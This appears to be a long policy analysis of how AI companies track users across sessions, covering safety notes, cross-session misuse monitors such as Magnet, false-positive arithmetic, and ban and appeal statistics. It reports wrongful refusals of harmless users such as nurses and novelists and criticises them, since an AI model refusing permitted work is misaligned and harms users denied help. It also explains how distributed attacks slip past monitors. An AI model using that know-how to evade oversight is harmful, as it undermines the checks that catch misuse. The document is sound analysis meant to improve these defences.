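If refusals carry over between sessions, one wrong refusal can lead to more. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 1% of a harmless user's borderline questions. Over ten such questions, the user has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal. If a recorded refusal makes the model warier and raises the rate to 10%, the user has about a 65% chance of another refusal in the next ten questions, and that refusal would also be recorded. One mistake in the first week could keep someone under suspicion for months. Carrying refusals over would also remove the remedy that worked in DeVilling's experiment, where a refusal spread to harmless requests within one chat and starting a new chat fixed the problem.

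A company can break the loop by recording what the user said rather than what the model did, counting the expiry date from the original remark, and not treating a cautious answer based on an old note as new evidence. Together, these measures make the objection much weaker against safety notes, but not against designs that count refusals. They also don't help a user whose original remark the note-writing model misinterpreted.

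On a shared account, carrying over context from an earlier session can also reveal one person's conversation to another. Suppose a teenager tells ChatGPT that he wants to die. The next day his mother uses the same account to ask about her sleeping tablets, and ChatGPT gently asks whether she is safe. She may find this odd and forget about it, or she may work out that someone else in the house has been saying something. Some parents would be grateful to find out that way, but the boy didn't choose to tell her.

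The usual reply is that the model can ask a general question without mentioning the earlier chat, and that a short expiry period limits the confusion. This helps with privacy more than with accuracy, since the model will still be responding to the wrong person. There seem to be no published figures on how often this happens. Keeping the note narrow reduces the number of cases because few people have one, whereas recording every refusal would affect a great many families.

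Another complaint is that users get no notice. OpenAI's help page on memory discloses in general terms that the company still uses context for safety when Memory is off. The page doesn't describe any way for users to find out whether a summary exists, read it or correct it. Someone who gets an unusually guarded answer can't tell whether it was caused by the question, the model or something they typed weeks earlier.

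A company has reasons not to tell users about the notes it keeps on them. Showing people their notes would help those with bad intentions learn what to leave unsaid, and a message telling someone that the company has a note about their suicidal thoughts could be dreadful to receive. The company could still let users add a correction, which the model would read alongside the note, without letting them erase the note. It also has to decide how the model should respond when a user asks directly whether it has such a note. If the model denies it, the safety feature depends on lying to people in distress. Data-protection law may settle part of this by giving some users a right to see what a company holds on them.

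Finally, some users may stop asking for help if they believe that an admission of suicidal thoughts will carry over into later conversations, and these are exactly the people OpenAI built the feature for. On the other hand, a person in crisis may be relieved not to have to explain everything again, provided the answer is kinder as a result and not just shorter. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because people's conversations with ChatGPT are so private. A referral would surely frighten people more than a note would, but nobody seems to have measured whether notes make people more or less willing to talk.

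The objections seem decisive against carrying over bare refusals, because doing so has so little benefit. They are weaker against a short-lived note about something the user actually said, though much still depends on whether the company can retract a mistaken note.

### Notes that survive their own withdrawal

Research on AI agents suggests that retracting a record is harder than it sounds. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, often with memory that lasts between sessions. Many memory systems mark an outdated fact as invalid instead of deleting it, which preserves the history for later audits.

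In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether that mark has any effect. They gave five memory systems a revoked company policy together with its replacement, and an agent then had to decide what to do. In one scenario, the old policy allowed exporting personal data to outside vendors and the new one prohibited it. The researchers ran nine such scenarios on nine models, ten times each.

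Two of the set-ups returned the revoked policy every time and ranked it above the current one. These were Graphiti with its default settings and mem0, though mem0 did so only after the researchers overrode a setting that normally filters out expired records. With these two set-ups, the agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43%). The rate ranged from 15% to 60% across models, and the more capable models were not reliably better.

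This happened because the model received the text of both policies but not the mark showing which one was invalid. The old policies also tended to use more absolute language, which may have helped them rank at the top of the search results. When Shen and colleagues added an instruction to disregard superseded facts, the unsafe rate fell only to 37%, since the model still couldn't tell which fact was superseded. When they filtered out revoked records before the model read anything, the rate fell to zero.

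Filtering works only if the system has recorded the withdrawal. In another set of tests, the researchers supplied ordinary text that contradicted an earlier policy and left the systems to notice. Three of the five systems recorded no revocation in any of the nine scenarios. Guessing which of two conflicting records is older is also risky. An early version of the researchers' own filter did this from the order of the search results. On one set-up it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

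These were company policies in agent memories, and OpenAI may store its safety summaries differently, but the similarity is still worrying. Suppose a note records that a user wants to poison her husband, and a reviewer later establishes that the husband is a character in her novel. If the system adds a correction but still gives the model the original note, the model may keep responding to her cautiously, particularly if the note is blunt and the correction is hedged. The company should remove the note from what the model can read, even if it keeps a copy for its own reviewers.

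Deleting the note may not be enough either. In their survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out that removing a source record leaves behind whatever the system derived from it. For example, if a scheduling assistant saves a user's medical restriction and later includes it in a summary, a new session could recover the restriction from the summary even after the original record is deleted. Lin and colleagues also warn that an agent may still store a fact it has stopped using.

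Similarly, deleting a ChatGPT chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. To correct a mistaken safety note, the company would have to find any later note that drew on it and any refusal or warning that followed from it. This is manageable if each note links to its source, but very difficult otherwise.

### A novelist, a nurse, a security researcher and a person in crisis

The novelist is writing a thriller in which a woman poisons her husband. ChatGPT declines to go into detail about the poison, and the next morning she opens a new chat to ask what a post-mortem examination involves. If ChatGPT has no record of the refusal, she gets her answer. A record of only the refusal makes her look slightly suspicious. Ordinary memory may even help her, because it probably includes the fact that she writes thrillers.

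A safety note should do a novelist no harm if it records that she asked about poison for a novel and expressed no wish to hurt anyone, though a better rule would be not to write the note at all. But if she pastes in three pages of a first-person narrator planning a murder without explaining that they are fiction, the model writing the note may attribute the narrator's wishes to her. A poisoner could also claim to be writing a novel, so the model answering them should keep withholding the dangerous detail from both.

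The nurse asks about overdoses because patients arrive having taken them, and a cautious model might refuse one of these questions. In the earlier calculation, 0.5% of harmless users had a refusal on record, but the figure might be 30% among nurses who use the service at work. If so, it would equal the figure for ill-meaning users, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the refusal would be no evidence of whether the nurse means harm. Keeping a record of refusals would then penalise people for having jobs that involve dangerous subjects.

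Her case also complicates any exemption for professionals. Nurses can be suicidal, and a nurse who has told ChatGPT that she wants to die should get a different answer about doses than she would have the week before. A note of what she said handles this properly. But if several nurses on the ward share one login, her colleagues will get the careful answers too.

Judging by its announcements, OpenAI hasn't extended safety summaries to cyber safety, so they don't cover the security researcher. If it did, it isn't obvious what a useful note would contain. Someone who tests a client's network for weaknesses asks for much the same things as someone breaking into it, and neither is likely to state an intent to hurt anybody. Without such a statement to record, the note would tend to become a list of suspicious topics and past refusals, and the researcher's list would be the longest. An outside monitor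 suits this case better. It can compare many sessions, which helps because a harmful project can be made up of innocent-looking pieces, as *Magnet* found. A person can also ask the researcher for proof of authorisation before doing anything drastic.

A person might tell ChatGPT on a Monday night that they don't want to live, then open a new chat on Wednesday with an ordinary-looking question about a medicine. A model with no record of the first chat may just answer it. Ordinary memory is unreliable here because the user may have turned it off, and because it might lead the model to raise the subject at a bad moment, such as when they are planning a holiday. A monitor may be too slow, and suspending the account would be about the worst response.

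A safety note works well in this case because a mistake does little harm. If the person is still at risk, ChatGPT can withhold the dangerous part, ask how they are and suggest someone to call. If they have recovered, or only wanted to know whether the medicine goes with alcohol, they get an answer that shows slightly more concern than they needed. This is true only if ChatGPT still answers the safe part of the question. A person who asks whether two medicines are safe together and gets only a helpline number may take them anyway.

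## Adding up a user's behaviour across sessions

A safety note depends on the user making an alarming remark. A user who spreads a harmful project over requests that each look harmless may never make one, and the model may never refuse anything.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this among the threats that the company's safeguards have to handle, and it has already happened. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign against thirty targets that Anthropic identified by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes analysing large volumes of conversations for patterns of misuse, partly to find harm that the company's standard detection misses.

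An outside monitor can join up a user's sessions to help decide on a sanction, without telling the model anything.

Refusals are the easiest thing to add up. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) lists repeated attempts after refusals among the signs of misuse to watch for. But a tally would include the owner of the locked phone, and it would miss any project in which the model helped every time.

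### Magnet's running inventory

*Magnet*, by Natalie Isak and Matthew Dressman, instead proposes adding up what the model has supplied. Experts first list capabilities, meaning model outputs that could form part of a harmful project, such as code that sends email. They group these into categories, such as phishing, and state which capabilities each category requires.

For each session, a language model reads the assistant's replies and marks whether the session supplied each capability on the list. Magnet then merges the marks from all sessions under one user ID, counting a capability as supplied if any session supplied it.

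Suppose a category requires five capabilities. A user's first session gets the marks 1 0 0 0 0, the second 0 0 1 0 0 and the third 1 0 0 1 0. The merged list is 1 0 1 1 0, or three out of five. The repeated first capability adds nothing, and neither would any number of unrelated sessions. The company chooses what fraction of a category triggers a flag. If it chose 60%, Magnet would flag this user. The flag also lists which three capabilities the user has and which sessions they came from, so a reviewer can check it.

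Magnet is designed to ignore the user's side of the conversation, because anyone can claim a good reason for a request, but what the model provided is on record. The drawback is that genuine reasons don't count either, so a consultant who runs phishing drills for company staff could collect the same marks as a fraudster. Isak and Dressman accept that intent matters and suggest tracking it as a separate signal.

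### The test on 336 scenarios

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios. The harmful scenarios came from simulated attackers pursuing phishing or an incendiary weapon. The harmless ones were a mixture of real ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts. One detector judged each session separately, another picked the 20 most suspicious messages from the user's whole history and judged them together, and the third was Magnet.

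Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a detector scores well only if both are high. The published percentages exactly fit a set of 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios, so we can work out the counts behind them.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmful scenarios caught | Harmless scenarios flagged |
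|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session by session | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% | 75 | 3 |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | About 95.5%, implied by the other two scores | 75.0% | 84.0% | 126 | 6 |

Joining the sessions made a large difference. Both detectors that did so caught at least 46 more harmful scenarios than the one that didn't. Magnet led the compressed history by only five scenarios out of 168, which could easily be chance.

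Magnet held up better in another test with much longer histories. Recall on a sample of 100 attacks fell from 59% to 43% for the compressed history and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. The scores in between went up and down, so Magnet's drop may be noise.

### When more history makes a monitor worse

A company could join a user's sessions by giving a capable model everything the user has ever typed. Azarafrooz (2026) tested this in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, using a benchmark called CSTM-Bench. It has an easier and a harder set, each with 26 attacks, 14 ordinary harmless scenarios and 14 harmless ones that resemble attacks, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request. In the harder set, individual sessions contain less evidence of an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the scenarios in three ways.

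| What the judge saw | Attacks caught, easier set (of 26) | Attacks caught, harder set (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary (of 14) | False alarms, attack-like (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| The whole history | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| A selection of up to 50 messages | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

On the harder set, giving the judge the whole history worked no better than giving it single sessions, even though the history fitted into the model's context. In six of those attacks, the judge spotted a bad session when it saw that session alone but missed the attack when it read everything. The many harmless sessions seem to have outweighed the few that mattered. The monitor therefore has to discard most of the history, and it is hard to know which parts to keep.

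Azarafrooz's design keeps the most suspicious messages. Isak and Dressman, who modelled their compressed-history detector on it, object that nobody can tell in advance which innocent-looking piece will matter later, so a monitor that discards pieces early may discard the wrong one. This is a good argument for Magnet's permanent marks, but Isak and Dressman's results don't yet show that the problem is large.

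Azarafrooz warns that the benchmark is too small for fine rankings. It is also too small for zero false alarms on ordinary scenarios to be very reassuring, since a monitor that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary users would still have about a 23% chance of raising no false alarms in 14 such scenarios. The attack-like scenarios are more informative about sanctions because they represent people like the security researcher, whose honest work looks suspicious when added up. The best of the three judges flagged 3 of the 14 attack-like scenarios.

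### One harmful user in 10,000

The 95.5% precision doesn't show that bans would be accurate on a real service, because the figure depends on half of the test scenarios being harmful, and the mix of real users is very different.

The measure that carries over better is the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. For Magnet it was 6 out of 168, or about 3.6%. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

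r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

If one user in 10,000 is harmful, a million users include 100 harmful ones. Magnet catches 75 of them, but it also flags about 35,700 of the 999,900 harmless users, or roughly 476 for every harmful user it catches. Only about 0.2% of the users it flags are harmful. If one user in 100 were harmful, that share would be about 17%.

The 3.6% rests on six mistakes, so the true rate in such a test could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. The rate might also be lower among real users, because some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks, which most people never attempt. But even if it were ten times lower, only about 2% of the flags would be correct.

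F1 hides this problem. Magnet's F1 of 84% would fall to about 0.4% among those million users, although the detector hasn't changed. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) rejects F1 for this reason and instead reports how much harm a monitor catches while flagging no more than 10% of harmless conversations. The benchmark's roughly 6,200 transcripts are scored separately, so it can't show whether joining sessions helps, but its scoring method would suit tests of that question.

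A limit of 10% is still far too loose for sanctions. Other published monitors also have false positive rates of a few per cent. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor tuned to flag at most 5% of harmless traces, each the record of one agent's work. If one user in 10,000 is harmful, Magnet's false positive rate would have to be about one in 13,000 for half of its flags to be right. Showing that a detector is that accurate would require a test on roughly 40,000 harmless users with no false positives.

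It also matters whether a false-flag rate is measured per conversation or per user. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that groups similar requests, even when they come from different accounts. With 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation, it caught 65.8% of attacks while flagging 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor with the same false-flag rate caught 55%. But the 1.47% is per conversation, and a user may have 100 conversations in a month. If the mistakes were independent, that user would have about a 77% chance of at least one false flag. In practice the mistakes would probably be concentrated on fewer users, which is better for most users and much worse for those few.

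### Marks that never expire

In *Magnet*, the marks are permanent. This catches a misuser who spreads a project over a year, but it also means that harmless users can only move closer to being flagged.

Suppose again that a category requires five capabilities and that three trigger a flag. A harmless user has a 2% chance of picking up each capability in any month, independently of the others. After one month, about one such user in 13,000 has been flagged. After a year about 7% have been, and after two years about 29%. These figures are invented, and a web developer who needs login forms and email code would be flagged much sooner, but the share of harmless users flagged is certain to rise as their histories get longer. A test on short simulated histories can't measure that rise.

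One remedy is to let marks expire. In the same example, a three-month limit would keep the share of harmless users with three marks at about 0.2% at any one time, but the company would miss projects that take longer than three months. Brown and colleagues had a related problem when testers attacked their monitor. Ambiguous examples stayed in its memory too long and caused a high false positive rate, so the researchers changed how the monitor removes duplicates and selects evidence.

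Magnet also finds only the kinds of harm that experts have thought of, because it has no marks for a new kind until someone writes a category for it. But reviewers can inspect and correct a written list, whereas it is hard to tell what leads a model to label behaviour "suspicious".

Finally, Magnet assumes that one user ID is one person. Someone who uses several accounts splits their marks between them. Shared logins get less attention. When five colleagues share one, Magnet merges their marks, and together they may complete a set that none of them holds alone. The same would happen to everyone using a company's app if the app sent OpenAI requests without safety identifiers and the monitor added up marks by organisation.

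### Review before sanctions

Automatic bans based on flags like these would be indefensible, because nearly everyone banned would be harmless. But the flags are useful for choosing whose history to examine. About one in 480 flagged users is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 users overall, so a further check can start with the flagged users.

Suppose a slower automated review keeps 90% of the harmful users it examines and 2% of the harmless ones, and human reviewers then keep the same shares of each group from the cases that remain.

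| Stage, per million users | Harmful users remaining | Harmless users remaining | Share who are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Magnet | 75 | About 35,700 | 0.2% |
| After deeper automated review | 68 | About 714 | 9% |
| After human review | 61 | About 14 | 81% |

At ten minutes a case, reviewers would spend about 130 hours on the second group, compared with nearly 6,000 hours to read every flag. But the table assumes that each stage's mistakes are independent of the others'. If the reviewers see only the list of marks, they will probably agree with the detector about the phishing consultant. They need evidence that Magnet leaves out, such as what the user said the work was for and whether the rest of the account fits that explanation. Some fraudsters will also have a convincing explanation, so a few of the 61 would get through.

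OpenAI uses a similar sequence for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. Accounts that reach a threshold may go to deeper automated review and, "in certain cases", to a person. That wording doesn't specify how many sanctions rest on automated review alone. On the API, the interface businesses use to build on OpenAI's models, a sanction can come before the review. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that access may stop temporarily while the company reviews suspicious activity, and that this may occasionally affect legitimate security work. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often the flags are wrong, which OpenAI doesn't publish.

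A reviewer also needs to know what set off the flag. Pramod and colleagues took harmful conversations and replaced the model's first harmful action with a refusal. With most of the models tested, monitors that were supposed to judge only the assistant's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. The researchers count these flags as false positives because the assistant did nothing wrong. A sanction, however, concerns the user, who did make the request. Still, a company that adds these flags to a user's record is partly counting refusals again, including the mistaken ones.

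Many flags also come early. When simulated users split harmful projects into smaller requests, the monitors that judged actions placed their first flag within the harmful stretch only 33% to 50% of the time. Most of the badly timed flags came before that stretch, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag helps stop a project, but it gives a reviewer less evidence for deciding whether to ban someone.

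A company can also act on a doubtful flag without suspending anyone. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI can switch GPT-6 Astra to a stricter setting in which it refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests. An outside monitor can therefore make the model more careful without passing it details of what the user did. Most people flagged by mistake would notice little, because they rarely ask about breaking into software. Security researchers could find the model much less useful, and OpenAI offers them a trusted-access programme with looser limits if it has checked their identity and work.

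## Warnings, suspensions and bans on accounts and organisations

AI companies mostly escalate from warnings to suspensions to bans, although a serious violation can lead to an immediate ban. Gradual escalation protects people who misunderstood a rule from harsher penalties and limits the harm when the company makes a mistake, but it also gives people who knowingly break a rule a few more chances to do so.

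### From a delayed answer to a ban

OpenAI has a step milder than a warning. Some requests about biology or cybersecurity trigger an extra automated check, which delays the answer and sometimes withholds it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a notice about such a check doesn't by itself mean the user has broken the rules, and advises users whose request is allowed to try again with a narrower one. It would be odd to then count the second attempt as a strike, so a company with this kind of check has to separate blocked requests from violations before it counts strikes.

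The next step is a warning, which can come with a deadline. OpenAI may deactivate an account if the user doesn't address the warning in time. A business might address it by removing a feature or blocking a customer, while someone chatting at home can do little more than stop the behaviour that prompted it.

Some suspensions are not punishments. OpenAI may suspend an account to protect its owner if it suspects that someone else has gained access. Users in Italy have 60 days to complete an age check, and OpenAI disables the accounts of those who miss the deadline until they complete it. A count of suspended accounts would therefore include some people whom OpenAI never suspected of wrongdoing.

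Anthropic also warns users when it believes their prompts violate its policy. It lists three grounds for a ban: repeatedly violating the usage policy, opening an account from a country where it doesn't offer Claude, and breaching its terms of service. Only the first fits a system of escalating sanctions. A warning would do little for someone in an unsupported country, because they can't correct the problem by changing how they use Claude.

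Google's rules for developers who use its Gemini models list escalating sanctions: an email, temporary limits on use, a temporary suspension and, as a last resort, closure of the account. Closure may extend to other Google services, so a user can lose much more than access to a chatbot. The New York Times reported in 2022 on a father who had photographed his small son's groin for a doctor. Google's systems flagged the picture as child abuse material, and the company closed his account, which held his email, photographs and phone number. The police cleared him, but Google did not give the account back. That case involved photo storage, not AI, but the same kind of login now gives access to Gemini.

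Microsoft has used automatic suspensions in image generation. When its Bing Image Creator blocked a prompt in 2023, it also warned the user that more violations might lead to automatic suspension. The message didn't say how many violations would lead to a suspension or how long it would last. For businesses that use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, Microsoft normally notifies the customer of abuse first and may suspend or end access if the abuse continues.

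Companies rarely publish the length of a cooldown. The clearest figure is in OpenAI's cybersecurity rules for business customers, where a block lasts seven days unless support lifts it sooner. A fixed length limits the harm of a mistaken block, because the block ends even if nobody reviews the case.

A cooldown also slows persistent users. Suppose a company pauses an account after every third refusal. If its model refuses 97% of the time, a user needs 23 attempts for an even chance of an answer, and has to wait through seven pauses. The pauses add up to a week if each lasts a day, seven weeks if each lasts seven days, and about four months if the first lasts a day and each later one is twice as long as the one before. Most impulsive users would have given up by then, while someone with a serious plan might have gone to another service after the first pause.

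### Anthropic's ban counts

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans. The figures come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and three editions of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025, January 2026 and July 2026). The percentages in the table are calculated from these counts, which Anthropic rounds.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
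|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The number of accounts Anthropic banned fell by more than a third in early 2025, doubled in the second half of the year and then rose almost eightfold, to about 63,000 a day in the first half of 2026.

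Anthropic doesn't explain the jump or break down the bans. One possible reason is growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports, from the company's filing to sell shares, that revenue also rose roughly eightfold, from $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If the number of accounts had grown at the same rate, Anthropic could have banned eight times as many without enforcing its rules more strictly. But much of the new revenue probably came from existing customers using Claude far more heavily, so the number of accounts probably grew more slowly.

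In August 2025, Anthropic mentioned only its usage policy as a basis for enforcement. By January 2026, it had added its terms of service and its list of supported regions. This change explains less of the rise in bans than it first seems to, because the January edition covers the second half of 2025, when there were 1.45 million bans, and most of the rise came after the new wording. Anthropic may still have started to enforce the regional rule much more strictly in 2026.

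The serious misuse that Anthropic has described publicly accounts for very little of the 11.4 million bans. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) reports that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, which is equal to 0.2% of that total. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) describes a report on cyber misuse that covered 832 accounts banned over a year, though there may have been others that Anthropic did not study. Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026. Even if each report led to a separate ban, that would be about one ban in 750.

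Most of the 11.4 million accounts were therefore probably banned for more mundane reasons, such as being opened in bulk or from an unsupported country. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, weakly supports this. It describes one person who lost an account 15 minutes after registering, before sending a message, and attributes many of the bans to black-market accounts and regional checks. But its evidence is mostly complaints from users, who may not know why Anthropic banned them.

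Appeals rose almost exactly in line with bans, which doesn't fit this explanation very well. People who open accounts in bulk should rarely bother to appeal, so if nearly all the extra bans had hit such accounts, appeals would have stayed near 52,000, or about 0.5 for every 100 bans. Some bulk operators may appeal every ban, but the new bans probably hit quite a lot of people who wanted to come back.

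Two changes came after the period in which Anthropic banned the 11.4 million, so they can't explain the jump, although they may well raise the next count. In July 2026, Anthropic gained the right to demand ID from some users. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company also expanded its systems for finding violations in August and September. In late October, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints from people who had lost their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents. If Anthropic treated those documents as proof of an unsupported location, it used a poor test, since a passport shows citizenship and many Russians live abroad.

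The next count will also be harder to compare with earlier ones because the rules have changed. The policy in force since 12 November 2026 bans using Claude to build networks of fake websites that sway search results and AI answers (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). The same revision dropped a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by political campaigns.

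Some rule-breaking accounts belong to paying customers. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, before it restricted their access. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion out of $33.2 billion. A company in that position has a financial reason to act slowly, and Anthropic told investors that stricter enforcement could reduce its growth.

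### Why reversals don't show how many bans were wrong

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, which was 3.3% of appeals and 0.12% of bans. People can cite whichever figure supports their view of the company, but neither is the rate of wrongful bans.

The share of appeals covers only people who appealed. Someone whom Anthropic wrongly banned has a better reason to appeal than a fraudster, which would make the figure too high. Reviewers may also reject valid appeals, particularly if they look at the same evidence that misled the detector, which would make the figure too low. The share of bans treats everyone who never appealed as correctly banned, but some wrongly banned users will have opened an account with a competitor instead of appealing.

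The number of wrongful bans equals the number of correct reversals divided by the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, then divided by the share of those appeals that succeed. Nobody has published either share. If both are one half, the 1,700 reversals imply 6,800 wrongful bans, or about 0.5% of the total. If only a tenth of wrongly banned users appeal and a fifth of those succeed, they imply 85,000 wrongful bans, or nearly 6%. The two sets of assumptions give about 168,000 and 2.1 million wrongful bans for the first half of 2026.

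The rise in successful appeals, from 3.3% to 10.6%, is ambiguous too. At the old rate, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans in the first half of 2026, but it reversed 42,000. It may have made more mistakes, become better at recognising them, or banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove, such as a wrong guess about their country.

Anthropic could settle much of this by having reviewers examine a random sample of a few thousand bans from scratch, whether or not the users appealed. This would take far less work than handling 398,000 appeals. The reviewers would need to see more than the original flag.

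### A three-strike rule

Many platforms sanction users after a fixed number of strikes. In a simple version, an AI company could count each refusal as a strike and ban an account at the third. AI companies don't publish their exact thresholds, so this rule is only an example, but its arithmetic illustrates the trade-offs in any such rule.

Limiting each account to three refusals works fairly well against someone who wants one dangerous answer. If the model refuses 97% of such requests, the user's chance of getting an answer before the third refusal is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%. Without the limit, the chance would be 46% after 20 attempts. The protection depends on the user keeping to one account, since eight accounts allow 24 attempts and raise the chance to about 52%.

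Suppose a three-strikes rule counts every refusal as a strike, strikes never expire, and the model wrongly refuses a harmless user in 1% of chats. Over 500 chats, that user should expect five strikes and has about an 88% chance of at least three. Nearly every frequent user would eventually lose their account, however well they behaved.

If strikes expire after 30 days and the user has 40 chats in that time, the chance of three strikes in a given month is about 0.75%. But the user faces that risk every month, and the three strikes can also be spread across two adjacent months. Over the same 500 chats, which take about a year, the chance that three strikes fall within 30 days of each other at some point is about one in five. That is much lower than 88%, but still far too high for a ban.

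The result depends heavily on how often the model refuses a particular person by mistake.

| Share of a harmless user's chats that the model wrongly refuses | Three strikes in one month of 40 chats | Three strikes in 500 chats if strikes never expire |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 0.001% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 0.75% | 88% |
| 5% | 32% | Nearly certain |

A nurse who asks about overdoses could easily be in the bottom row while most users are in the top one. A company that looked only at its average error rate might conclude the rule was safe, and would then ban a large share of the nurses who use its product within months.

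Shared accounts cause a similar problem because the account holder collects everyone's strikes. An account shared by four people with 40 chats each would have about a 22% chance of three strikes in a month at the 1% rate, compared with 0.75% for one person's account. OpenAI forbids account sharing, partly because several users make a violation more likely. The rule lets the company blame the account holder, but it doesn't stop families from sharing, and a parent may think it unfair to be banned for a child's questions.

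Expiry also lets a patient user keep trying. Someone who makes two attempts a month never has three live strikes, and after a year has made 24 attempts, with about a 52% chance of having received at least one answer. A company can limit this by keeping strikes for serious violations much longer than strikes for minor ones. It can also count only violations that a reviewer has confirmed, which helps harmless users more than any change to the expiry date. If reviewers overturned nine in ten wrong refusals, a user in the middle row of the table would move to the top one.

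### Whether warned users reoffend

Escalating from warnings to suspensions and bans makes sense only if many people stop after a warning. The best-known evidence comes from social platforms, which have issued strikes for much longer than AI companies have.

YouTube gives a channel a warning for its first violation and strikes for later ones. The first strike stops the channel from uploading for a week, and a second within 90 days stops it for two weeks. YouTube removes the channel after a third strike within the same 90 days. When YouTube announced this system in 2019, it said that 94% of users who receive a first strike never receive a second. In 2023, when it began offering warned creators a short training course, it said that more than 80% of creators who receive a warning never violate its policies again.

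Meta published a similar figure in February 2023, when it softened its penalties on Facebook. It found that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break its rules again in the next 60 days. It also concluded that it was restricting too many people over minor or mistaken violations, such as a joke that its systems had taken literally. Meta therefore began to rely more on explanations for the first few strikes and reserved month-long posting blocks for people with many.

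These figures are a good reason not to ban people for a first minor violation, since most of them would not have caused further trouble. But they don't show that the warnings worked, because neither company compared warned users with similar users it had left alone, and many would have stopped anyway. Suppose a platform gives 2% of its harmless users a strike each year, at random. The following year, 98% of the users who got a strike will not get another, even if they never read the warning.

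The platforms also count only the violations they detect. Some users will have learned to avoid detection, left the platform or opened a new account, and they all look reformed in these statistics. Meta's 60-day period is short, and one in five users broke the rules again within it.

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2023), Manoel Horta Ribeiro, Justin Cheng and Robert West came closer to measuring an effect. They studied 412 million Facebook comments, each of which Facebook's software had scored, acting on those above a threshold. Comments just above and just below the threshold were almost alike, so a difference in what the commenters did next was probably due to the moderation. Deleting a comment led the person who wrote it to comment less and break the rules less often, and the second effect lasted longer. Hiding a comment had an effect too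 small to distinguish from chance.

That result suggests that a visible response from the platform can change behaviour. But deleting a comment is closer to refusing a request than to warning an account, and people who quarrel on Facebook often act on impulse. A chatbot user with a plan has no audience to lose and may see a warning only as information about what the company can detect. Warnings probably work best on people who broke a rule without noticing, and a service with many such users will get good results from starting with warnings and escalating to suspensions and bans.

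Anthropic publishes counts of bans and appeals but not of warnings, so outsiders can't calculate how many warned Claude users are later banned. The company could publish that figure without revealing anything useful to people who misuse Claude. A comparison with unwarned users would be even more valuable. To make one, a company could delay the warning for a random half of minor cases and compare the two groups a few weeks later.

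### When the customer is a business

A sanction on a business account can affect many people who depend on it. If the tutoring company gets a warning about its chemistry student and can't stop the requests within the deadline, usually seven days, every student loses access to GPT-5.

A week is a short deadline for a small developer. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, an older thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the owner of an app with thousands of users describes receiving such a warning. The owner didn't run every input through a moderation filter because that would slow the app down, and expected to need more than 14 days to find the problem, fix it and release an update. In response to the warning, the owner planned to add the filter and ban repeat offenders, which is the kind of change a warning is meant to prompt.

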